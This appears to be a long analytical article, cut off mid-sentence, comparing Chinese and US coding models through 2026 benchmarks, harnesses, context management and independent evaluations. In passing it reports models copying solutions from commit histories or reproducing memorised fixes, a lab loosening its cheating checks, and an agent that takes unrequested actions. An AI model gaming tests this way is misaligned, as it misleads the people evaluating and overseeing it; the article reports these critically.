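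Sparse attention can miss something the model needs. *GLM-5* compares sparse and ordinary versions of Z.ai's base model on texts of 128,000 tokens. The sparse version did better on SQuAD, a reading test (86.0 against 79.7), but worse on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents (63.0 against 66.3). Sparse attention may sometimes have left out one of the documents, though a three-point difference could also be noise. These tests also use texts much shorter than a million tokens and involve no coding. At the launch of GLM-5.2, Z.ai said that a million-token context is "easy to claim" but much harder to keep reliable in real engineering work, The Decoder reports.

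### What to keep in the context

An agent that adds 3,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps would fill a million-token context window three times. The harness can make room by shortening the conversation, a technique developers call context compaction.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) distinguishes several methods of managing an agent's context. Masking deletes material, usually the output of old tool calls, by a fixed rule. In summarising, the default in commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a model writes a short account of the work so far, and the agent continues from that. Masking is cruder but can work about as well, because a summary can leave out something the agent needs. If the summary of the spreadsheet repair omitted that a fixed width had broken an older test, the agent might try the fixed width again.

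Huawei's harness limits this risk by compressing in stages and storing the originals. It shortens logs and code changes by fixed rules before using a model to summarise anything, and it keeps recent steps in more detail than old ones. It moves large items out of the context, leaving a brief summary or a label that the agent can use to fetch the full text. It also collapses repeated failed actions into a short record, so an agent stuck in a loop doesn't fill its context with copies of the same error.

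Context management raised the BrowseComp score of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in early 2026, from 60.6 to 74.9, according to the model card. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Search fills the context with pages that turn out to be useless, so the benefit may be smaller in coding.

Z.ai included compaction in the reinforcement learning of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on long tasks, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Training across a summary allows the final test result to reinforce summaries that kept what the agent later needed. It also complicates the method. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2's attempts were so long that Z.ai divided them into pieces, which it could not easily compare as a group. The team therefore went back from GRPO to the older method with a second network. Z.ai has not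 disclosed the full training method, so it is unclear how much compaction added to GLM-5.2's results.

### Several agents on one task

Splitting a task among several agents saves time and keeps each agent's context smaller, because each agent reads only the material for its own part. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, a system in which the model decides how to divide a task and creates sub-agents to work on the parts simultaneously. According to Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K2.5, the swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, with no roles or workflow fixed in advance. Moonshot reports that the swarm finishes up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The speedup isn't proportional to the number of agents, because some steps must wait for others and the results have to be combined.

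On WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate pieces of information, the swarm raised K2.5's score from about 73 to 79. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4, only 3.5 points above a single agent with context management. Context management alone provided most of the swarm's improvement over the plain agent.

Software is harder to divide, since one agent's edit can break another's work. DeepSeek's harness has an experimental mode, Agent Team, in which a lead agent creates teammates and gives them tasks. They all edit the same copy of the code, so each immediately sees the others' changes. They send each other messages, and a shared board records who is responsible for what and which tasks must wait. The lead can interrupt a teammate, and it reviews and tests the combined work at the end.

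DeepSeek compared V4.1 Flash working alone and in a team, with the same time limit. The ProgramBench figures are the share of attempts that scored at least 0.95 on hidden tests, and the FrontierSWE v2 figures are average scores over five attempts.

| Benchmark | Time limit | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench (172 tasks) | 1 hour | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| | 8 hours | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (tasks without GPUs) | 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
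| | 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The team of agents outperformed the single agent at every time limit. But a team can use much more computation in eight hours than one agent can, so the comparison doesn't show that teams use computation more efficiently. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary. It compared the best team set-up it had observed with the best single-agent one, which can overstate how well both perform.

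### How much comes from the harness

The clearest test of the harness's contribution is DeepSeek's. It ran the same V4.1 Flash weights on the same tasks in eight set-ups and changed only the harness:

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal mode | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard mode | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
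| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

Switching V4.1 Flash from the worst harness to the best raised its score by 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench. Letting it reason more, by raising its effort setting from 25 to 100, added 8.2 points on each benchmark and required about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The choice of model mattered more on DeepSWE, where DeepSeek reports 54.4% for the older V4-Flash, almost 20 points below V4.1 Flash's best result. On Terminal-Bench, the older model scored 82.7%, and replacing it gained only slightly more than switching harnesses did.

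Two of the simplest harnesses did best, which seems to count against complex systems for memory and coordination between agents. But DeepSeek gave every agent a million-token window and stopped it after 500 steps, so many runs may never have needed compaction. In Huawei's tests, the harness seemed to matter more on longer tasks. With Opus 4.5 at the same effort setting, Huawei's harness solved 22 of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours, while a minimal harness solved 15. On tasks under 15 minutes, the two were less than three points apart. The seven-task difference could be chance, and Huawei's team warns that its comparisons cover whole systems and don't isolate the harness.

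When running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Huawei's harness scored 84.0%, Claude Code scored 83.8%, and the benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, scored 80.4%. The difference between Huawei's harness and Claude Code is well within the margin of error.

### An agent that finds its own work

DeepSeek set up a team in 2026 to build harnesses and released DeepSeek Harness as open source on 13 August, according to *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry in a directory of AI software. On 31 October, the team announced Super-agent, a prototype that runs on DeepSeek Harness. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that Super-agent can monitor developers' group chats for coding problems and suggest solutions without being asked. According to its manual, the aim is to take "as little human attention as possible".

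TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026) describes a more controlled system, Super-agent, which works on one GitHub repository and receives requests there or, optionally, through the workplace chat app Feishu. It turns authorised requests into separate jobs, each with its own folder and agent session, and posts results such as pull requests in the original conversation. A web page lists issues that need human attention. The prototype grew out of the DeepSeek team's daily work. Neither outlet reports how often developers accept its fixes.

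In the spreadsheet example, the user noticed the crash, decided it was worth fixing and wrote the issue. With Super-agent, a complaint in a chat could be enough to start the work, and a developer might first hear of the job when a patch arrives. The developer then has to judge whether the agent understood the complaint, whether the change was needed and whether the code is right, which passing tests show only in part. If the agent misread the chat, it may have spent hours solving the wrong problem, and there may be no written issue to compare the patch with.

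## What the developers report about their own models

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published a table in which the model came within six points of the best US model on every public coding test. But Moonshot acknowledged in the launch post (Kimi, 2026) that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Z.ai publishes similar results on its model cards, the pages that accompany downloadable weights, such as *GLM-5.2-FP8* from June and *GLM-5.3* from August. The table below lists the main coding results from these three pages and from DeepSeek's tests of V4.1 Flash.

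| Test | Model | Score | Date (2026) | Tester and harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GLM-5.1 | 58.4% | June | Z.ai, OpenHands |
| | GLM-5.2 | 62.1% | June | Z.ai, OpenHands |
| DeepSWE | GLM-5.2 | 46.2% | June | Z.ai, mini-SWE |
| | Kimi K3 | 67.5% | July | Moonshot, Kimi Code |
| | GLM-5.3 | 66.9% | August | Z.ai, mini-SWE |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.5% to 74.2% | September | DeepSeek, eight set-ups |
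| FrontierSWE | GLM-5.2 | 74.4 | 16 June | Proximal |
| | Kimi K3 | 81.2 | 16 July | Moonshot, Kimi Code |
| | GLM-5.3 | 78.1 | 14 August | Proximal |
| SWE-Marathon | GLM-5.1 | 1.0% | June | Abundant AI |
| | GLM-5.2 | 13.0% | June | Abundant AI |
| | Kimi K3 | 42.0% | July | Moonshot, Claude Code |
| | GLM-5.3 | 42.5% | August | Z.ai, Claude Code |

Two outside companies, Proximal and Abundant AI, ran some of Z.ai's tests. The labs still decided which results to publish. When they ran the tests themselves, they also chose the harness and the other settings.

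### Faults in SWE-bench Verified and Pro

GLM-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher than GLM-5.1 on SWE-bench Pro. The public set has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so the gain is about 27 tasks. OpenAI found in 2026 that many tasks in both Pro and the older Verified set are flawed, which weakens what would otherwise be a modest but useful sign of progress.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified first. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

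The most common fault was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another task, the original developer had fixed three bugs at once. The issue describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

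Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the set, so a model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Differences between the top models therefore depended partly on how many faulty tasks each one solved, and a model can solve those by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't clearly ask for.

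OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. OpenAI tested no Chinese model, so the audit isn't evidence that Chinese scores are more inflated than US ones. But Chinese labs also train on public code. Alibaba removed benchmark tasks from the pull requests it collected, though the same fixes can also appear in release notes and online discussions.

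In the same article, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that advice in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, AI agents inspected the tasks and ran their tests, then five engineers reviewed each task the agents had flagged. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

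The two estimates can both be right, because a broken task isn't always impossible. OpenAI's human reviewers judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests that covered too little, and such tests can pass a wrong patch. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70% without knowing the answers in advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

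GLM-5.2's 27 extra tasks are far fewer than the roughly 220 that OpenAI considers broken. Moonshot left Pro out of K3's table in July, and Z.ai reported no Pro score for GLM-5.3 in August.

### What the longer tests ask for

FrontierSWE gives agents open-ended technical projects, such as optimising a compiler or training a model for protein prediction. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them.

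Proximal released the second version of FrontierSWE in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, including rewriting git in the programming language Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and training a weather-forecasting model. An agent has up to 20 hours for each task and makes five attempts. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 100%, so partial progress counts, and all models use the same simple harness.

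SWE-Marathon has similar tasks, such as building a compiler or speeding up kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. It also checks for cheating, since an agent asked to build a product could import a finished one. PostTrainBench gives an agent a GPU and measures how much the agent can improve a small language model by training it. DeepSWE is closer to ordinary programming. Its tasks are based on active open-source projects, but Epoch AI says its makers wrote them from scratch, so there was no published fix for a model to memorise.

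Newer tests show larger differences between models that score alike on older ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, seven of the eight models in Z.ai's August table scored between 85.0% and 88.8%, and GLM-5.2 was last with 81.0%. On version 3.0, GLM-5.2 solved 4.6% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 28.3%. Rankings can also change from one test to another. GLM-5.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 62.1% to 58.6%, but lost to it on DeepSWE, 46.2% to 70%.

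One reason for the wider gaps on long tasks is that errors accumulate. If two models don't correct their mistakes, one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete it about 95% of the time. Over 300 steps, those rates fall to about 5% and 22%. Scores on short tests are also often near the maximum, where faulty tasks and the choice of harness can easily affect results by more than the two or three points between models.

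The long tests also have weaknesses. FrontierSWE v2 has only 34 tasks, so each is worth almost three points. A model's standing can also differ between long tests. In June, GLM-5.2 was less than a point behind Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE. On SWE-Marathon, it scored only half as much as Opus 4.8, as The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports.

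### Comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2

Moonshot's launch table lists K3 at 42.0% on SWE-Marathon and GLM-5.2 at 13.0%, but the scores come from different test conditions. According to Kimi's K3 model card, Moonshot ran K3 in Claude Code on a July version of the tasks, with the GPU tasks recalibrated for the H20 chips it used. Moonshot took GLM-5.2's score from Z.ai, which got it from Abundant AI's June run.

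Opus 4.8, which appears in both sets of results, scored 26.0% in June and 40.0% in July. The model was nominally the same, so the new conditions may have added as much as 14 points. In August, Z.ai reported a score of 19.4% for GLM-5.2 on version 1.1 of the test. That score reduces K3's lead over GLM-5.2 from 29 points to about 23, though K3 still scores more than twice as high.

In Moonshot's table, K3 scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE and GLM-5.2 scored 67.3. These are "dominance" scores, which seem to depend on the other models in the comparison. Between 16 June and 16 July, GLM-5.2 fell from 74.4 to 67.3, Opus 4.8 from 75.1 to 66.7, and GPT-5.5 from 72.6 to 64.9, which would make sense if stronger models had joined the ranking. Scores from different months in the table above are therefore not strictly comparable, and none is comparable with the 28.2% average that DeepSeek reported for a single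 V4.1 Flash agent on version 2.

Moonshot ran K3 on FrontierSWE in its own harness, Kimi Code, and took GLM-5.2's results from the public leaderboard. But where K3 has scores in two harnesses, Kimi Code gave it little or no advantage. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, it scored 72.9% in Kimi Code and 73.7% in Claude Code.

K3 also finished ahead of Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, 42.0% to 35.0%. When Fable 5 refuses a request because of its usage policy, Claude Code passes the request to Opus 4.8, which happened on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot acknowledges that this fallback may have lowered Fable 5's score. But Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% on its own, so the use of a weaker model can't easily explain Fable 5's 35.0%. Switching models in the middle of a task may have lowered the score, or the difference may be chance.

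Some rivals' scores changed after launch. Moonshot first listed Fable 5 at 84.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, almost four points behind K3. The later model card lists it at 88.0%, which leaves K3 ahead by 0.3 points.

### How much GLM-5.3 improved

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai's results for it are a better comparison of training methods than most. The company attributes the whole improvement to post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim of a 50% gain on its private Code Bench. The gain is relative, from 23.4% of tasks solved by GLM-5.2 to 34.5% by GLM-5.3, according to Verdent's *GLM 5.3 Review*, a blog post from a software vendor. GLM-5.3 also used about 75,000 tokens per task, down from 96,000.

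The public tests show similar results, but Z.ai changed some of the conditions between the two models. On DeepSWE, it allowed GLM-5.2 two hours per task and GLM-5.3 six. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it compared GLM-5.3's 88.2% in Claude Code with GLM-5.2's 81.0% in another harness, although GLM-5.2 had scored 82.7% in Claude Code.

The extra time doesn't seem to explain the gain on DeepSWE. Every model on the benchmark's public leaderboard runs in mini-SWE, and according to Verdent, the leaderboard lists GLM-5.3 at 69% (±3 points) and GLM-5.2 at 44% (±2). Z.ai reported 66.9% and 46.2%, so the improvement on the leaderboard is slightly larger than the one Z.ai claimed.

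Z.ai also changed how two of the long tests detect cheating. In one SWE-Marathon task, it replaced checks on imported code, which it considered too broad, with a language model that inspects the solutions. It made a similar change to PostTrainBench's checks for outside AI services. Z.ai says the old checks rejected honest work, which is plausible because fixed rules often do. But Z.ai has an interest in the scores, and outsiders would need the full records of the attempts to confirm that the new checks are as strict.

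### Long runs as demonstrations

Developers also publish accounts of single long runs. When Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026, it claimed that the model could work on one task for up to eight hours. In its best-known example, the model built a Linux-style desktop. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reports that the model received a single prompt and no starter code. After each round, it reviewed its work and decided what was missing. After eight hours, it had built a web application with a file browser, a terminal, a text editor and other programs.

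According to an article on the brokerage site Futu, the run took more than 1,200 steps, and no person tested or reviewed the code during it. The model wrote and passed some tests of its own. The article equates the result with a week's work for four developers, but that is an estimate and doesn't measure whether the code is good enough to maintain. The model also set its own requirements as it went along, which is easier than meeting a customer's.

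A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An eight-hour run by GLM-5.1 therefore doesn't show that it has an eight-hour time horizon. An agent can spend eight hours on a job that would take a programmer one hour, and a single successful run isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

Z.ai's other two demonstrations had numerical goals, which makes them easier to judge. In one, GLM-5.1 tuned a database that finds similar items. daily.dev's *GLM-5.1* reports that the database reached 21,500 queries per second after more than 600 rounds, compared with 3,547 in a single session of 50 turns. Many of the attempts along the way failed, according to a talk summarised in Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*. In the other, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.1 made GPU kernels run 3.6 times as fast, while Claude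 Opus 4.6 achieved 4.2 times and was still improving at the end.

Alibaba's main example for Qwen3.8-Max is oh-my-cli, the agent framework the model built from scratch. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* describes others, including one in which the model reproduced and then improved on a research paper's results, and one in which it ran a simulated online shop. Because oh-my-cli is on GitHub, anyone can test it and read its code. But they can't tell from the finished code how many earlier attempts failed or how much guidance the staff put into the original instructions.

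In Moonshot's most ambitious example, K3 used open-source design software to lay out a small processor for running a tiny language model in one 48-hour run. In simulation, the design generated more than 8,700 tokens per second. Moonshot calls this an early proof of concept and doesn't report making the chip or say how many runs it tried. In its more controlled kernel test, several models each had up to 24 hours in identical sandboxes to speed up the same four programs. K3 performed about as well as Fable 5, which a third party had tested. Moonshot also says an early version of K3 did most of the Moonshot team's kernel work late in development.

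Moonshot also says that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in daily use, with a "noticeable gap in user experience." K3's output can become unstable if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session with another model. K3 may also make decisions the user didn't expect when it meets a small obstacle or an unclear request, which Moonshot links to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training. The company advises developers who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions.

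## What independent tests find, and how large the gap is

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has run some of the most detailed outside tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best US models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

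### How CAISI runs its tests

CAISI downloaded the weights of both models and ran them on its own cloud servers. Testers who use a hosting company instead can get lower scores because of faults in that company's set-up. CAISI checked its own set-up by reproducing the developers' results on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. It used the closed US models through cloud services. For the July capability tests, it ran them without their outer safety filters so that refusals would affect the scores less.

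In the coding tests, all the models worked in the same simple harness and had the same token budget per task. CAISI weights the tokens by type:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input includes the conversation again each time the model rereads it. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of new material, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000 tokens. That is within CAISI's 1 million limit for its own coding test, PortBench, but over the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified.

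Equal budgets prevent a model from getting a better score just by using more computation. They also disadvantage a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer, as Chinese models often do. V4.1 Flash, for example, scored higher when DeepSeek let it reason for longer. Neither CAISI report gives how many attempts ran out of budget, so it is hard to tell how much the limit lowered the scores of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

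### SWE-bench Verified and PortBench

In PortBench, an agent has to rewrite a working command-line tool, a program operated by typing commands, in another programming language. For example, it might have to turn a Python program that sorts and filters log files into a Rust program that behaves the same way. The score is the share of hidden tests the new program passes, so a partial port earns partial credit. CAISI built PortBench and has not published the tasks.

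The two reports give these scores:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. The two models' standard errors on PortBench are 4.5 and 2.6 points, so chance can't explain the 36-point gap. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored 18 points below the older Opus 4.6.

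Contamination of the Chinese models may explain part of the gap between the two tests, since it would raise their scores on the public SWE-bench Verified tasks but not on PortBench. But other results in the same table suggest it isn't the only cause. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench, so the tests rank US models differently too. And GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper US model, has almost the same pair of scores as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Models at this level may typically have respectable SWE-bench scores and low PortBench scores, whichever country they come from.

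Training is another likely cause. If other labs train their models on repairs to existing code, as Alibaba did, the models can become good at such repairs without seeing any test questions. Rewriting a whole program requires different skills, such as designing its structure and noticing undocumented behaviour.

SWE-bench Verified also compresses differences between top scores because some of its tasks are faulty. Converting the scores to odds, the ratio of successes to failures, partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and about 5 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, so the gap is still much larger on PortBench.

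Chinese models have improved a great deal on SWE-bench Verified. In tests that CAISI (2025) published in December, DeepSeek's original R1 scored 25.4, Kimi K2 Thinking 56.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5 63.0. If CAISI's settings stayed the same, V4 Pro had passed GPT-5 by more than 10 points by April 2026. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was no better than V4 Pro, which came out about two months earlier.

### A single number for ability

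A percentage depends on how hard the test is. CAISI therefore estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using item response theory, a method that exam researchers developed for students and questions. Model i has ability θᵢ, task j has difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When a model's ability equals the difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converted the abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

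V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of 28 points. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 51 percentage points on the hard task and 9 on the easy one. Even models of quite different ability will therefore score close together on a test that the leading models have nearly mastered. On OTIS-AIME, a school mathematics test, for example, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

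The calculation works for single tasks but can't be applied directly to a benchmark's average. If every SWE-bench Verified task were equally hard, V4 Pro's 74% would imply about 98% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The gap is smaller because the benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither solves, some of them faulty.

The method also assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. But a memorised answer or specialised training can make a task easier for one model only. A single ability score also can't show that Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5 at the SWE-bench repairs and worse at porting. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

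### Objections to CAISI's eight months

CAISI measures a model's lag as the time since a US model first had similar ability. It rated V4 Pro close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. By the same measure, GLM-5.2 lags by about six months.

Some of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the tests. The V4 Pro analysis gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning. The only abstract reasoning test in the published table is ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. CAISI's July results include no such test. If GLM-5.2 is also weak at abstract reasoning, leaving out tests of it would have made the lag look shorter.

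PortBench's tasks are secret, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents anyone outside CAISI from checking them for mistakes. When OpenAI did this kind of check on SWE-bench Pro, it found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. CAISI says it plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them. But another reasonable set, or different weights for the subjects, could give a different estimate of the gap in months. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, which writes the export rules for AI chips, so confirmation from outside the department is useful.

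*How far behind are open models* (Tveit Ihle and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. Håvard Tveit Ihle works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and runs WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The paper divides most of the benchmarks into steps of five percentage points. For each step, it measures the time between a closed model first reaching that score and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these steps on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 reached them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

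By the spring of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Since mid-2024, the gaps have been about the same when only Chinese open-weight models are counted. Tveit Ihle and colleagues suspect that developers of open models fail to remove some test questions from their training data, train towards the tests, or both.

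Their method has its own biases. Most benchmarks don't test every model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether untested models would have reached a score first, and the human authors overruled some of its judgments. Several private benchmarks also test open models on outside hosts, which may run them slightly worse. CAISI avoided that problem and still found that V4 Pro lagged by eight months, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain most of the gap on private tests.

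GLM-5.2 came out after this analysis. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on WeirdML and a year behind on SimpleBench, a private test of common sense with trick questions. But it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new test of office work that Artificial Analysis released after GLM-5.2's launch, so Z.ai could not have trained the model for it. Chinese models therefore don't always fall further behind on new or private questions.

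### Building larger pieces of software

Most of these tests say little about long software projects. Two academic benchmarks from 2026 do, though neither includes a model newer than April.

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an old version of an open-source project, a list of the features added in the next version, and two hours to build them. The 115 tasks come from 17 projects, and the typical human solution changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files, far more than in SWE-bench Pro. A task counts as resolved only if every feature passes its tests, but Xu and colleagues also report the average share of features completed, weighted by complexity.

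*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, each requiring a complete business application with a web interface, a database and user permissions. The specifications average about 4,400 lines. Each test runs after the tests it depends on. If users can't log in, for example, the grading program skips the tests that need a logged-in user and gives no credit for them.

| Model | RoadmapBench, resolved | RoadmapBench, weighted completion | SaaSBench, score |
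|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 69.2% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 49.7% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.9% | 43.9% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 48.6% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.3% | 45.3% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8% | 43.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.2% | 42.4% | 6.0% |

The RoadmapBench scores are from the OpenHands harness, and the SaaSBench scores are from Claude Code. Opus 4.7 leads clearly on both, but V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.4 on SaaSBench. On RoadmapBench, V4 Pro did almost as much of the work as GPT-5.4 but fully completed 21 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.4. V4 Pro often built several features and then failed on another, which matters to a customer who needs the whole version.

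These rankings are not very stable. Each model made only one attempt at each RoadmapBench task. When Xu and colleagues switched to another harness, V4 Pro's score fell from 18.3% to 10.4%, while GLM-5.1's rose slightly to 20.9%. On SaaSBench in OpenHands, GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 36 steps and seven minutes, while V4 Pro averaged 223 steps and almost an hour and a half. GPT-5.4's low score may therefore reflect stopping too early as much as a lack of skill. Some of the SaaSBench team work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model came last.

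Almost all the failures on SaaSBench happened early. Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the applications that two agents built. In 63.5%, the software never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it opened but lacked essential structure. Only 3.8% got far enough for incomplete business rules to be the main problem. Even the best US model scored only about a fifth of the available points, so no model tested in the spring of 2026 could do this kind of work.

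Time horizons, which the US research organisation METR publishes, would be a more direct measure. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models* gives METR's last result for a Chinese model, Kimi K2 in November 2025, as 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. That was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, a lag of more than eight months. The two lengths roughly fit a model in which errors accumulate at a constant rate per minute, which would put the 80% horizon at about 19 minutes. No METR result for a Chinese model from 2026 appears to be public.

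### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, which news reports often use to compare Chinese and US models. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists nine tests in the August 2026 version of the index. Only two of them, Terminal-Bench and SciCode, are mainly about programming, so the index is only partly a measure of coding skill.

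Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that in April the best open-weight models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, three points behind the leader. In its tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 67% and Kimi K3, released three months earlier, scored 13%. K3 had scored about 88% on version 2.1 in Moonshot's own tests, so version 4.0 is much harder.

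Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November, K3.1 Pro's index score had fallen to 47, while Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader had grown from 3 points to 18 in about a month.

Part of that change came from a new version of the index. Other models' scores also fell between versions:

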